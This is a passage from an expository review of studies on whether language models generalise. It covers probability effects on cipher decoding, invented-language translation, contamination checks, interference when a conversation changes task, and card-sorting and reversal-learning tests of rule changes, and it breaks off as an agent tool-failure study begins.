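A cleaner way to control for difficulty is to keep the procedure fixed and change only how likely the answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They argued that a network trained to predict internet text should be more accurate when the task, the input or the correct output is common, even if the task has only one right answer and probability ought not to matter. They tested this prediction on 11 tasks.

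One test was the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "Well" into "Jryy", and a shift of 12 turns it into "Iqxx". Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but it decoded the same message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

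GPT-4's mistake is a fluent sentence, whereas a person who miscounts letters usually produces a misspelt word. This suggests that GPT-4 recovered a few letters and filled in the rest with something people might write.

Arithmetic gave a similar contrast. GPT-4 answered correctly when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

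The researchers varied the three kinds of probability separately:

| What varied | GPT-4's task | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Putting sentences into Pig Latin, a word game that rearranges the sounds of English words | 42% | 23% |
| The correct output | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The correct output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
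| The input | Encoding a sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

The two rows on outputs are the strongest evidence. The instruction is the same throughout and the number of steps hardly differs, so a longer procedure cannot explain the gaps of 38 points in deciphering and 44 in reversing words. The input's probability mattered less than the output's, as the researchers had predicted.

Guessing likely words from context can help, as it usually does when people decipher a smudged letter. But if GPT-4 could apply the cipher reliably, it would not need to guess. Its scores suggest that it applied the rule unreliably and filled in the rest with likely text, which works only when the message is predictable.

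### What training for reasoning changed

These scores all came from 2023 models, before developers began training models to reason at length. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

On the cipher, o1-preview decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages and 47 percent of the least probable, compared with 51 and 13 percent for GPT-4. Training for reasoning had raised accuracy on both, but accuracy still depended on how probable the message was, and the gap grew from 38 points to 45. In all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

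The gap between common and rare tasks closed, at least on the original test items. For example, o1-preview scored 100 percent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent at forming them from the second letters. Scores this high would hide any remaining preference for the common task, so the researchers made two tasks harder. In one, every word in a list began with "i", which forced the model to compare later letters, and it sorted substantially better from A to Z than from Z to A. In the other, a shift cipher, the model did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on the most probable messages, but better with 13 on the rest.

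The gap closed on easy items and reappeared on harder ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because the model still favours likely text as it writes, or because it favours lines of reasoning that end in a likely answer. They also suggest that a component that runs code could help, since it would involve no judgement of probability. The high scores with tools in *The Deterministic Horizon* are consistent with this.

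o1-preview dates from September 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The base-9 results are older still, and none of the four models in that study was a reasoning model. Two-digit sums are probably too easy to test a current reasoning model, just as the acronyms were too easy for o1-preview, so perfect scores would not show that the gap had closed. A fair repeat would need sums long enough to cause errors in base 10 as well.

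### Languages that the models knew only from a description

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, went further and invented languages whose correct sentences resemble almost nothing on the web. They were testing a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, in which surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain everything a model writes. The prompts described each language's rules but gave no sample answers.

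The researchers tested four models in five settings: GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B without it, OLMo-2-32B and Llama-3-70B. (The study's text names GPT-4o, but its table of model details lists GPT-4.) Llama was the only base model. The researchers collected 50 separate outputs per rule in each setting, and worded most rules three ways so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

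The first family of rules uses pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qj" and "vx". The first prompt asks for an ordinary story. The second lists the rare pairs as the building blocks of a possible language but asks for a story in English. The third gives the same list and asks for a story in that language. If models just repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third prompts should produce similar text. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0 percent of letter pairs after the first prompt, 0.2 percent after the second and 56.6 percent after the third. Some of the English stories did pick up pairs from the list, but the instruction had a much larger effect.

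In the second family, every clause has an extra verb that adds nothing to the meaning and ends in "-qw". Under a stricter version, this verb should also feel random and be unrelated to the main verb. That goes against a strong habit of language, since neighbouring verbs are usually related. The researchers measured how close the two verbs were in meaning and found them further apart under the stricter rule in all five settings. The models still made many mistakes. GPT-4o once wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which adds an unrelated verb but puts the ending on the wrong one.

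The third family is translation, which has an answer key. In the easier task, the models translate between two invented languages in which the same endings mark different tenses, and in which Mary's mother is "she-before-Mary". The harder task uses digits and punctuation. Zero is a space, 3 is a pronoun, 4 marks its possessive, 5 makes it female, 7 is a father, 75 a mother, 6 is the possessive of a noun and 8 is a cat. The verb "to be" is 9, a 5 after it marks the past, an exclamation mark means a positive feeling and a dash ends the sentence. "Her mother's cat was happy" is therefore:

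354 0 756 0 8 0 95! –

Written without gaps, this is `354075608095!-`. The code has about 17 rules, and a model has to apply most of them at once to get the test's two sentences right.

| Task | Llama, the base model | The other four settings |
|---|---|---|
| Story in rare letter pairs | Used more pairs than in an ordinary story, but not reliably more than when the prompt merely listed them | Used far more pairs when told to |
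| Extra verbs | Less related verbs under the stricter rule | The same |
| Translation with letters | Closer to the answer than random strings | The same, with Qwen and GPT-4o generally ahead |
| Translation with digits | No detectable success | Qwen with reasoning far ahead; OLMo had no detectable success |

On the digit task, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and some of its translations matched the answer key exactly. The next best setting, GPT-4o, reached 0.06. Qwen has the same weights with and without reasoning, so the large difference between its two settings must come from the written steps.

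These exact matches are the best evidence in the study, because it is hard to see how a model could produce such strings from surface patterns alone. In the translation with letters, Llama only beat random strings. That is much weaker evidence, because copying "Mary" and a few endings from the prompt would also bring an output closer to the answer. That prompt even included one finished word of the target language, the word for John's grandfather.

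The base model's results are mixed. Llama changed its choice of verbs in response to an instruction about meaning, which the strong parrot view doesn't allow for. In its stories, the median share of rare letter pairs was 0.04 percent, but the mean was 9 percent, so some of its 50 outputs must have used them heavily. Zimmerman and colleagues interpret this as an ability that exists after next-token training but has little effect on what the model writes. Their five settings differ in too many ways to show which part of the later training strengthens that ability.

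Familiar forms still affected performance in all the models. The story in rare letter pairs has essentially one requirement, while the extra verbs involve two or three. Even so, most settings did worse on the story, which allows no ordinary English. The researchers stress that their ranking of the tasks is rough because each task is scored differently. The ranking fits the earlier experiments, in which models could follow an unusual instruction but did so less reliably as the output moved away from common text.

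### Whether the training text already contained the answers

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training text, can make memory look like reasoning. The simplest check is to search the training text for the test items, as Radford and colleagues did with eight-word sequences for GPT-2. Such a search finds exact copies but easily misses paraphrases, and outsiders cannot do it when a developer keeps the text secret.

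The two older designs deal with the problem differently. Wu and colleagues claimed only that their changed tasks were less common in training than the usual ones. They pointed out that the web probably includes some of the changed tasks, in which case the gap could be even larger for a truly new task. McCoy and colleagues made task frequency part of the experiment. If accuracy rises with frequency, exposure in training is the likely reason, whether the model memorised items or just had more practice.

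Zimmerman and colleagues needed tasks that were truly new, and used three main checks:

1. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. The only match was a paraphrase of one rule, found at most four times per collection. The examples they could inspect were about embroidery files and email links.
2. They looked up what usually follows the wording of the translation prompts in those collections. The program found the longest ending of a prompt that occurred there and counted the tokens that came next. In 12 trials, the most common next token was part of the correct answer once, and it never matched the first three characters.
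3. They counted how many tokens the correct answers take up. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, store common sequences as single pieces and split rare ones up. The answer in digits needed about three times as many tokens per character as an English story.

The checks make it very unlikely that a model had memorised the answers, but they are weaker evidence that it hadn't been trained on similar material. One of the collections contained over 420,000 matches for "conlang" or "constructed language", so models have been trained on a great deal of text about invented languages. The successes support the ability to apply new rules within a familiar kind of puzzle, which is a narrower ability than handling any new task.

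The researchers could check OLMo's training text, which is public, but OLMo had no detectable success on the digit task. The exact translations came from Qwen, whose training text is not public. In early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule that the researchers had shown it weeks earlier. They consider it very unlikely that their rules reached the tested models this way, but cannot exclude it. New rules would be easy to invent, and success on them by a model with public training text would be much stronger evidence.

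## What a change of task in mid-conversation costs

People often use one conversation for several jobs. A user might ask a model to summarise six news articles and then paste in an algebra problem. The new request is explicit, unlike a rule that changes without notice, but the summaries are still in the context. If a model weighs every task that its context could fit, the old one should still have some influence. If the model did much worse on the algebra problem than it would without the summaries, that would suggest its ability depends on being surrounded by similar text, which is a sign of spurious generality.

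### Measuring the influence of an old conversation

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, define what a model should ideally do. Call the old conversation h, the new request u and the reply r. A model is robust to the switch if its reply is independent of the old conversation once the request is fixed:

p(r | u, h) = p(r | u)

The model should reply as if the user had opened a new conversation. This standard only makes sense for unrelated tasks, because ignoring earlier turns is a mistake when the new task depends on them.

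To measure how far a model falls short, they take r*, the answer the model finds most probable with no history, and compare its probability without and with the old conversation:

sensitivity = average of log [ p(r* | u) / p(r* | u, h) ]

Suppose r* has a probability of 0.8 in a fresh conversation and 0.4 after the earlier conversation. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A positive average means the history made the model less confident in its original answers, and a negative average means it made the model more confident. Increases and decreases can cancel out, so a model with an average of zero isn't necessarily robust.

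The measure needs no answer key, so a developer could use it on real conversations, but it doesn't distinguish a worse answer from a better or reworded one. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the sensitivity was 3.13 when algebra followed summaries and 3.04 when film reviews did. Both values mean that the original answer became more than 20 times less probable, yet accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on algebra and by only 0.8 percent on the reviews. The highest value in these tests, 31.51 for Llama 2, came from algebra questions that followed other algebra questions, with no switch of task.

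### Six turns of one task, then one of another

In the main experiment, each conversation had six turns of one task followed by a single item from another. The researchers filled in the correct answers to the first six turns so that a model's own earlier mistakes could not affect the result. They then compared the model's accuracy on the final items with its accuracy on the same items without any history.

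| Model | Change in algebra accuracy after six summaries | Change in sentiment accuracy after six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −7.6% ± 4.5 | −1.0% ± 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | −10.4% ± 11.3 | +0.1% ± 1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | −19.3% ± 1.2 | +1.8% ± 0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −22.6% ± 7.3 | −0.8% ± 0.6 |

The sentiment task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. Its results are more reliable because the test had about a thousand reviews and every model got at least 86 percent of them right with no earlier conversation. Most switches to this task changed accuracy by 3 percent or less. The largest loss was 5.3 percent, for Llama 2 when it switched from algebra.

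The algebra results rest on 99 multiple-choice questions, so a few answers can produce a dramatic percentage. The losses are relative to each model's accuracy without a history, which was 58.6 percent for GPT-4 and 21.2 percent for Mistral. GPT-4's loss of 7.6 percent and Mistral's loss of 22.6 percent therefore both come to between four and five questions. Mistral's accuracy without a history was also below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it had little ability in algebra to lose. GPT-3.5's error bar is wider than its loss. An appendix of the same paper lists a change of 0.00 percent for GPT-4 after the same switch, probably because the appendix reports one run rather than an average.

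Some switches improved performance. Mistral's algebra score rose by 12.2 percent after six film reviews, while GPT-4's fell by 9.2 percent. Gupta and colleagues found no correlation between the losses and the length of the earlier answers, and only a weak correlation between the losses and how different the two tasks were.

All four models date from 2022 or 2023, and even they changed task when the user asked. GPT-4 still got more than half of the algebra questions right, while a model that had gone on summarising would have got almost none. The experiment is therefore evidence that switching modestly disturbs performance on a hard task, not that models are unable to switch.

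### Two baselines for two questions

Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, tested models that accept images as well as text, and they calculated the cost differently. They compared a conversation that switches task with one that has been about the new task all along:

switch cost = 100 × (score after a different task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

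The choice of baseline can matter more than the switch. Suppose a model has these scores on one task:

| What comes before the test item | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Five items of the same task | 75 |
| Five items of a different task | 57 |

The change from the no-history baseline is 100 × (57 − 60) / 60 = −5 percent, and the change from the same-task baseline is 100 × (57 − 75) / 75 = −24 percent. A second model that was unaffected by the old conversation would score 60 after the switch. It would be perfectly robust by the 2024 definition, but its switch cost by the 2026 formula would still be 20 percent because it no longer benefits from five worked examples.

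The no-history baseline helps a user decide whether to open a new conversation, since it shows whether the old one hurts performance, while the same-task baseline helps with deciding whether to group similar jobs together. Kawarada and colleagues chose the same-task baseline because both conversations then have the same number of earlier turns, so the mere presence of a history can't explain the difference.

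The choice between the two baselines can even determine whether a change of task appears to help or hurt. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4's score for summaries was 14 percent higher after six questions about tweets than with no history, and 59 percent higher after six other summaries. The same figures give a loss of 28 percent under the 2026 formula, which compares the score after the tweets with the score after the summaries.

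This makes it easier to interpret the large losses in the 2026 study, which covered six tasks and four models (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma-3n, Qwen3-VL and Pixtral), with one, three or five earlier items. After five text items, scores on image tasks were 19 to 43 percent lower than after five items of the same image task. When the switch was from images to text, the loss was only 1 to 8 percent. The largest drop was 62.6 percent, for GPT-4.1-mini when questions about pictures followed three mathematics questions. Some of these losses must come from lacking the help of earlier items from the same task, rather than from harm caused by the switch, but it is impossible to tell how much without a score for each task with no earlier items.

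Other differences between the old and new tasks mattered less. Changing the kind of answer required, such as from a label to a sentence, significantly increased GPT-4.1-mini's loss, by 6 to 7 points, when there were three or five earlier items. It had no significant effect on Gemma-3n or Pixtral. Whether both tasks needed reasoning made no significant difference for any model. None of the four models was a flagship, so the results are only indirect evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

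### Length, format and instructions given in pieces

A conversation that changes task is longer than a fresh one, and its earlier answers may have a different form. Either difference could lower a score even if the switch itself had no effect.

To test whether the length of the conversation mattered, Gupta and colleagues replaced the old task with random exchanges that the models had generated. Sentiment accuracy did not change for Llama 2 or Mistral, but algebra accuracy did, especially Llama's. They concluded that the change of task was the main cause of the losses in their study, but this is hard to maintain for Llama's algebra accuracy, which also changed after the random exchanges.

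Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of length from that of irrelevance by padding some prompts with neutral literary text and others with passages from unrelated documents. On questions that required combining several facts, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 85 percent right with no padding, 82 percent with neutral padding and 72 percent when unrelated passages made up 80 percent of the load. When all the unrelated material came before the question's own material, as in a conversation that has changed topic, it scored 78 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that irrelevant content does more harm than length alone, because only one of the five models gave usable results. Three scored zero even on prompts without padding, and many of GPT-4o's answers broke off early.

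Format can lower a score even when the model's answer is correct. In the 2026 image study, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to questions about pictures averaged 1.69 words after other such questions and 3.69 words after mathematics questions. In one case it wrote "Yes, the leaves are large," which was correct but did not match the expected answer, "yes." Kawarada and colleagues attribute the longer answers to the text history, which they think makes the model wordier. But the mathematics questions were multiple choice, so their answers were short. GPT-4.1-mini may instead have returned to its usual style once it had no one-word examples to copy. Format also affected the 2024 results, in which GPT-3.5 and Mistral tended to give unreadable answers more often after a switch to multiple choice.

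Performance can also fall in a long conversation when the task stays the same. Users often explain what they want bit by bit, and a model may lose track of a requirement or commit itself too early. Adapala cites a study of 200,000 simulated conversations, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which performance was 39 percent lower over several turns than in a single turn. Such a drop can occur within one task, so it is distinct from a switch cost, though both may well affect a real conversation.

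### Old values that intrude on new ones

Suppose a user moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday and then to Friday. The task stays the same, but the model has to use Friday and ignore the two earlier days. Earlier learning can disrupt recall of newer information, which psychologists call proactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a stream of updates to 46 variables, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat". Each variable received between 3 and 400 values, mixed in with updates to the others, and the model had to report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. At 400 updates, the largest models remained relatively accurate, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to about zero.

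The errors support interference as the cause. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually one of the variable's own recent values. With more updates, the models gave much older values, and with still more, they often gave values that had never appeared in the stream.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that fixed the number of updates and varied only how many variables the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when it had to report two variables and less than 5 percent right when it had to report all 46, a drop that prompt length alone cannot explain. However, each variable had just as many old values in both cases, so this test shows the effect of tracking many variables at once more directly than the effect of old values.

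Model size predicted resistance to interference, but the maximum length of text a model could accept did not. In three of the four pairs of models compared, the version that reasoned in writing did no better, though the reasoning versions often ran out of space beyond about 100 updates. The tests ended in May 2025 and included models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families. Wang and Sun cite earlier studies in which people's recall also suffered from old values but levelled off as more were added.

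### Irrelevant examples and side tasks

Earlier material does the most harm when it suggests a competing answer. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026), from a separate research group, kept a target problem fixed and varied the surrounding text. In one task, the model had to infer a rule, such as adding an exclamation mark, from pairs of codes and apply it to a new code. The prompt also contained examples of other rules. Making these examples more similar to the target, without changing their number, lowered average accuracy from 52.3 to 21.0 percent. In another task, the model followed a named item through a chain of changes. More similar distractors raised accuracy slightly in that task, from 93.8 to 97.8 percent, probably because the item's name made it clear which chain mattered.

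The same benchmark adds side tasks. Before solving the target problem, the model has to remember three words, count how often "the" appears or multiply 34 by 26, and it reports both answers at the end. These are average accuracies on the target problem for five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights:

| Target problem | No side task | Remembering words | Counting "the" | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
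| Arithmetic word problem | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chain of changes | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Rule from examples | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Most of the losses are small, and the averages don't show some odd results. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 58.5 to 73.0 percent on the word problems when it also had to remember three words.

The researchers then tested larger models on real documents. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a question about one scientific paper or contract passage while four others were also in the prompt. In some prompts, they also had to answer questions about the other four. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the extra questions, GPT-5's score fell from 42.3 to 29.0 on papers and from 59.7 to 54.6 on contracts. Claude's fell from 29.9 to 22.0 on papers and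 from 71.3 to 63.1 on contracts. Asking for a summary of the other documents instead lowered scores by only 2 to 3 points. Some of the drop may come from changes in wording, which can also lower this score.

### Two tasks held at once

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) is the most recent test of whether one task impairs another. In it, models count a row of identical items. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it counts correctly more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

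For the double task, they put a second problem before the row and asked for both answers. They measured Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash five times in each condition. Two conditions were controls, with extra text to read but little extra work. The figures below the first row show what share of its normal counting capacity each model kept:

| What came before the row | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
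|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 items | 357 items |
| Control: a grid problem with the answer printed | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Control: a passage and a question about it | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Following a chain of links | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Applying a rule to a row of cells | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Applying a rule to a grid of cells | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Only one result clearly differed from the controls. When Claude had to follow a chain of links, its counting capacity fell by a third in all five measurements, to between 62 and 64 items. It followed the chain correctly every time, so only its counting got worse. Gemini's drop with the grid was too small and variable to separate from the effect of a printed answer and the same amount of text. Claude counted about as well with the grid as with the controls, but it got only 65 percent of the grid answers right, so its performance on the grid may have suffered instead.

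In single measurements, the row rule seemed to reduce capacity to 0.72 of normal for Claude and 0.64 for Gemini, but the reduction disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated the test five times. That is a reason to be cautious about the small algebra losses of 2024 too.

They also tried the experiment on three open models, but it failed because, in two of them, the controls alone shortened the count. Qwen3.6-35B kept little more than half of its capacity after text that gave it almost nothing to do. In such a model, the mere presence of earlier text could fully explain a drop in performance after a change of task.

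## Whether a model notices a rule change that nobody announces

In the task-switching experiments, the user said what the new task was. When nobody announces a change, the only sign is that an answer that used to be right is now wrong. This is harder for a text predictor because almost everything in its context still supports the old rule. To adapt, it has to give one recent failure more weight than a long run of successes.

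### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists developed in the 1940s, measures how readily people give up a rule that has stopped working. The player matches each card to one of four options by number, colour or shape. The player isn't told which of these is the rule, only whether each match was right. After a while the rule changes without warning.

Suppose the card shows two yellow crosses. Option 1 is one red circle, option 2 is two green triangles, option 3 is three blue crosses, and option 4 is four yellow stars.

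The right answer is 2 if the rule is number, 3 if it is shape and 4 if it is colour. If the rule has just changed from colour to shape, answering 4 is a perseverative error because it follows the old rule. Answering 2 is an ordinary error. Even a perfect player usually makes one perseverative error after each change, since nothing else reveals the change, so the important measure is the number of perseverative errors after the first.

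de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave a text version to six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Each model sorted 102 cards, with a new rule every 10 to 15 cards, and the researchers repeated this with 30 variants of the prompt. The models had to answer with the option number alone. They got 27 to 44 percent right, compared with about 77 percent for people in an earlier study. Perseverative errors made up another 31 to 50 percent of their answers.

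Scores this low are weak evidence about switching in particular. Colour was the rule in two of the six blocks, so a model that matched every card by colour would have scored about a third. The models did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule, and their accuracy fell over the conversation. They seem to have had trouble finding any rule from feedback, whether or not the rule had just changed.

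Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with three models that accept images as well as text. In their version, the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row and the test ended after 64 cards, which leaves room for five such runs. Each model took the test ten times in each of four conditions. The table gives the average number of runs completed, which was 4.73 for a group of 30 people:

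| Model | Images, direct answer | Text, direct answer | Images, written reasoning | Text, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

When the models answered directly, they usually failed to get ten correct answers in a row, so the rule never changed. The published averages and standard deviations imply that 12 of the 30 direct tests with text reached one rule change and none reached a second. If perseverative errors can occur only after a change, those 12 tests averaged about 31 such errors each over the roughly 48 remaining cards. So a model that found a rule mostly kept using it after it stopped working. With written reasoning and text, Claude made only 6.3 perseverative errors per test, about five of which were unavoidable.

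In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten newer models with reasoning turned on. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row, and a model's score for each rule was 5 divided by the number of answers it needed, so one error followed by five correct answers scored 5/6, or 0.83. A rule the model never completed scored zero.

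In the easier text version, eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85. The other two, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 0.30 and 0.23 despite their reasoning. Eleven people scored 0.82, or 0.86 when they could look back at earlier cards, as the models always could. GPT-5 never returned to a rule that feedback had already eliminated. Qwen chose an eliminated rule on 73 percent of the turns where it could make that mistake.

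Some models scored much lower when the cards were shown as pictures instead of text. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.11 and o4-mini from 0.79 to 0.35, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same in both formats. A model that misreads a card also misinterprets the feedback, so a low score with pictures does not necessarily mean that the model has trouble with changing rules.

### What explains the conflicting scores

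Written reasoning explains most of the conflict. In the study by Hao and colleagues, it raised Claude's score from half a run to five with the same weights and the same kind of cards. de Langis and colleagues deliberately left it out to compare automatic responses, since people take the test under pressure to answer quickly. But a person still has about a second to recall what just failed, while a model that must answer at once cannot write down a hypothesis. The result from de Langis and colleagues is best understood as showing a limit on what these models can do in a single step.

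Their prompts probably lowered the scores further. Only one of the three main wordings included a warning that the rule might change. In the original wording, the example intended to show matching by number paired two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which match by shape. The colour example paired two red circles with one red circle, which match by shape as well as colour. Haznitrama and colleagues told the models that an error meant either a mistake or a changed rule, which makes the test easier because the model no longer has to infer that the rule can change.

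Hao and colleagues tested the effect of removing one sentence from their prompt, which explained that the rule would never combine two features, such as colour and shape. Without it, Gemini completed 2.6 runs instead of 4.8, GPT-4o 3.5 instead of 4.6 and Claude 4.7 instead of 5. Still, flawed prompts cannot be the main cause of the low scores, because the models in this study also failed when they answered directly, using the same instructions that worked well once they could reason.

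Newer models did not always do better. On the easier text version, GLM-4.6V did much worse than its predecessor, GLM-4.5V, which scored 0.77. Size did not help either in the 2025 study of open models, where the Qwen2 model with 7 billion weights got 44 percent right and the one with 72 billion got 40 percent. All the newer models wrote out their reasoning, so these results don't show whether a newer model could pass while answering directly.

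The test is famous, so models' training data certainly includes descriptions of it. To check whether models were relying on memory, Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. Models again failed when they answered directly and scored high when they reasoned, so memory of the usual wording is an unlikely explanation for the results. But the logic was unchanged, so a model might still have recognised a familiar kind of puzzle.

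### Reversing answers to words not yet seen again

In card sorting, a player who notices a rule change still has to search for the new rule. If there are only two possible rules, one error is enough to show that the other now applies. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used this simpler design, which psychologists call reversal learning, to test whether a model infers that the whole situation has changed or relearns its answers one at a time.

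On each trial, the player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5 and a wrong one earns nothing. The task has two hidden contexts, and every answer that is correct in one is wrong in the other. The context changes every 15 to 32 trials without notice.

Suppose the correct answers have been left for "baf" and "zir", and right for "teq" and "dru". Then the context changes, and the words come up in the order below. Three kinds of player would answer as follows:

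| Word | Correct answer now | Relearns each word separately | Flips its next answer after a loss | Infers that the context has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baf | right | left (wrong) | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| teq | left | right (wrong) | left (correct) | left (correct) |
| zir | right | left (wrong) | left (wrong) | right (correct) |
| dru | left | right (wrong) | left (correct) | left (correct) |

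All three miss "baf", because nothing has revealed the change yet. The player who infers the change then gets "teq" right without having seen it in the new context. Zeng and Wang therefore measured accuracy on the first different word after each change. They classed a session as showing inference if this accuracy, across all its changes, was significantly above chance.

In the sessions that passed, accuracy rose from near zero on the first word after a rule change to over 90 percent on the second for people and about 80 percent for models. Zeng and Wang take this shared jump as evidence of a common mechanism, but they had used answers to that second word to decide which sessions passed. Sessions had 9 to 15 changes, and a player in a session with 12 needed at least ten correct answers to pass, so an average of about 80 percent is close to the minimum for passing.

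The share of sessions that passed is better evidence. Eleven base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights passed 16.2 percent of sessions. Guessing would pass at most 5 percent, so next-token training alone sometimes produces this behaviour. Over all sessions, though, the base models got only 45 percent of the deciding words right. Larger models passed more often than small ones, and proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally passed more often than open ones. People passed significantly more often than models.

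The comparison somewhat favours people. Zeng and Wang dropped 17 of the 58 human sessions because overall accuracy was below 80 percent, while a model only had to perform above chance just before the changes. People and models also received different feedback. A person who wrongly answered "left" for "baf" saw a reward of $0, while the model's context always listed the correct answer and its reward, whatever the model had predicted. For the model, a change therefore appeared as a new answer beside a familiar word.

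As the table shows, a player who simply flips the next answer after a loss would also pass, because the sorting uses only the first different word. A model with this habit would flip its answer after a surprising entry in the list instead of after a loss. The next word, "zir", would reveal the habit, so a stricter criterion would require correct answers to all three remaining words. A player who reverses every answer until the next surprise would still pass, because that policy is correct when there are only two contexts and they are opposites. Adding a change that reverses only some of the words could distinguish this policy from a broader ability to infer contexts.

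### Signs of the hidden context inside the models

Zeng and Wang also examined the open models' internal states just before each answer, using two measures from neuroscience. For the first, they trained a simple classifier to identify which of the two contexts applied, using the internal states for some words, and tested it on other words. Chance accuracy is 50 percent, and a high score means the model represents the context in much the same way across words.

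The second measure, parallelism, compares directions. For each word, one subtracts the average internal state in one context from the average in the other. This gives a vector v, the direction in which the state moves when the context changes. Parallelism is the average cosine between these directions:

parallelism = average over pairs of words of (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

It equals 1 if the change of context moves every word's state in the same direction, and is near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

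In sessions that showed inference, the classifier was 85 percent accurate on new words, compared with 75 percent in other sessions, and parallelism was 0.50 compared with 0.41. The models distinguished the words themselves almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so the difference was specific to context. The difference was clearest in the later layers. Zeng and Wang compare this pattern with recordings from the human hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, where an earlier study had found a similar pattern when people made such inferences.

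Some of the difference between successful and unsuccessful sessions may come from differences between models. Larger models produced more of the successful sessions and also tended to have a clearer internal record of the context. Comparing successful and unsuccessful sessions of the same model would remove this problem.

Two interventions provide stronger evidence. In the first, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the base models on new sessions with different nonsense words, using ordinary next-token prediction of the answers and rewards. The share of sessions showing inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 percent, and accuracy on the deciding word rose from 45 to 77 percent. Parallelism rose from 0.48 to 0.64, although the training did not directly target it. The models could therefore learn the skill and apply it to unfamiliar words, but they learned it from many examples of the same game, so the result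 does not show that the skill would carry over to another kind of hidden change.

The second intervention trained the models only to make the directions for context, answer and reward more parallel, without training any predictions. The share of sessions showing inference rose to 43.2 percent, and accuracy on the deciding word rose to 63 percent. Accuracy rose by 21 points when the training was restricted to the higher layers, but by only about 5 when it was restricted to the lower ones.

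This suggests that the internal arrangement contributes to the behaviour rather than just resulting from it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training method grouped the internal states by the true context and the correct answer, so it gave the models information about the solution as well as a tidier arrangement. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would show how much of the gain came from each.

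### When an agent's working tool fails

In practice, a hidden change may be a service that stops working in the middle of a job. This matters for agents, which are models that call tools, such as a calendar search program, and receive the results in their context. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools for finding a meeting time. Only one group worked at any moment, and the agents could not tell which from the tool descriptions.

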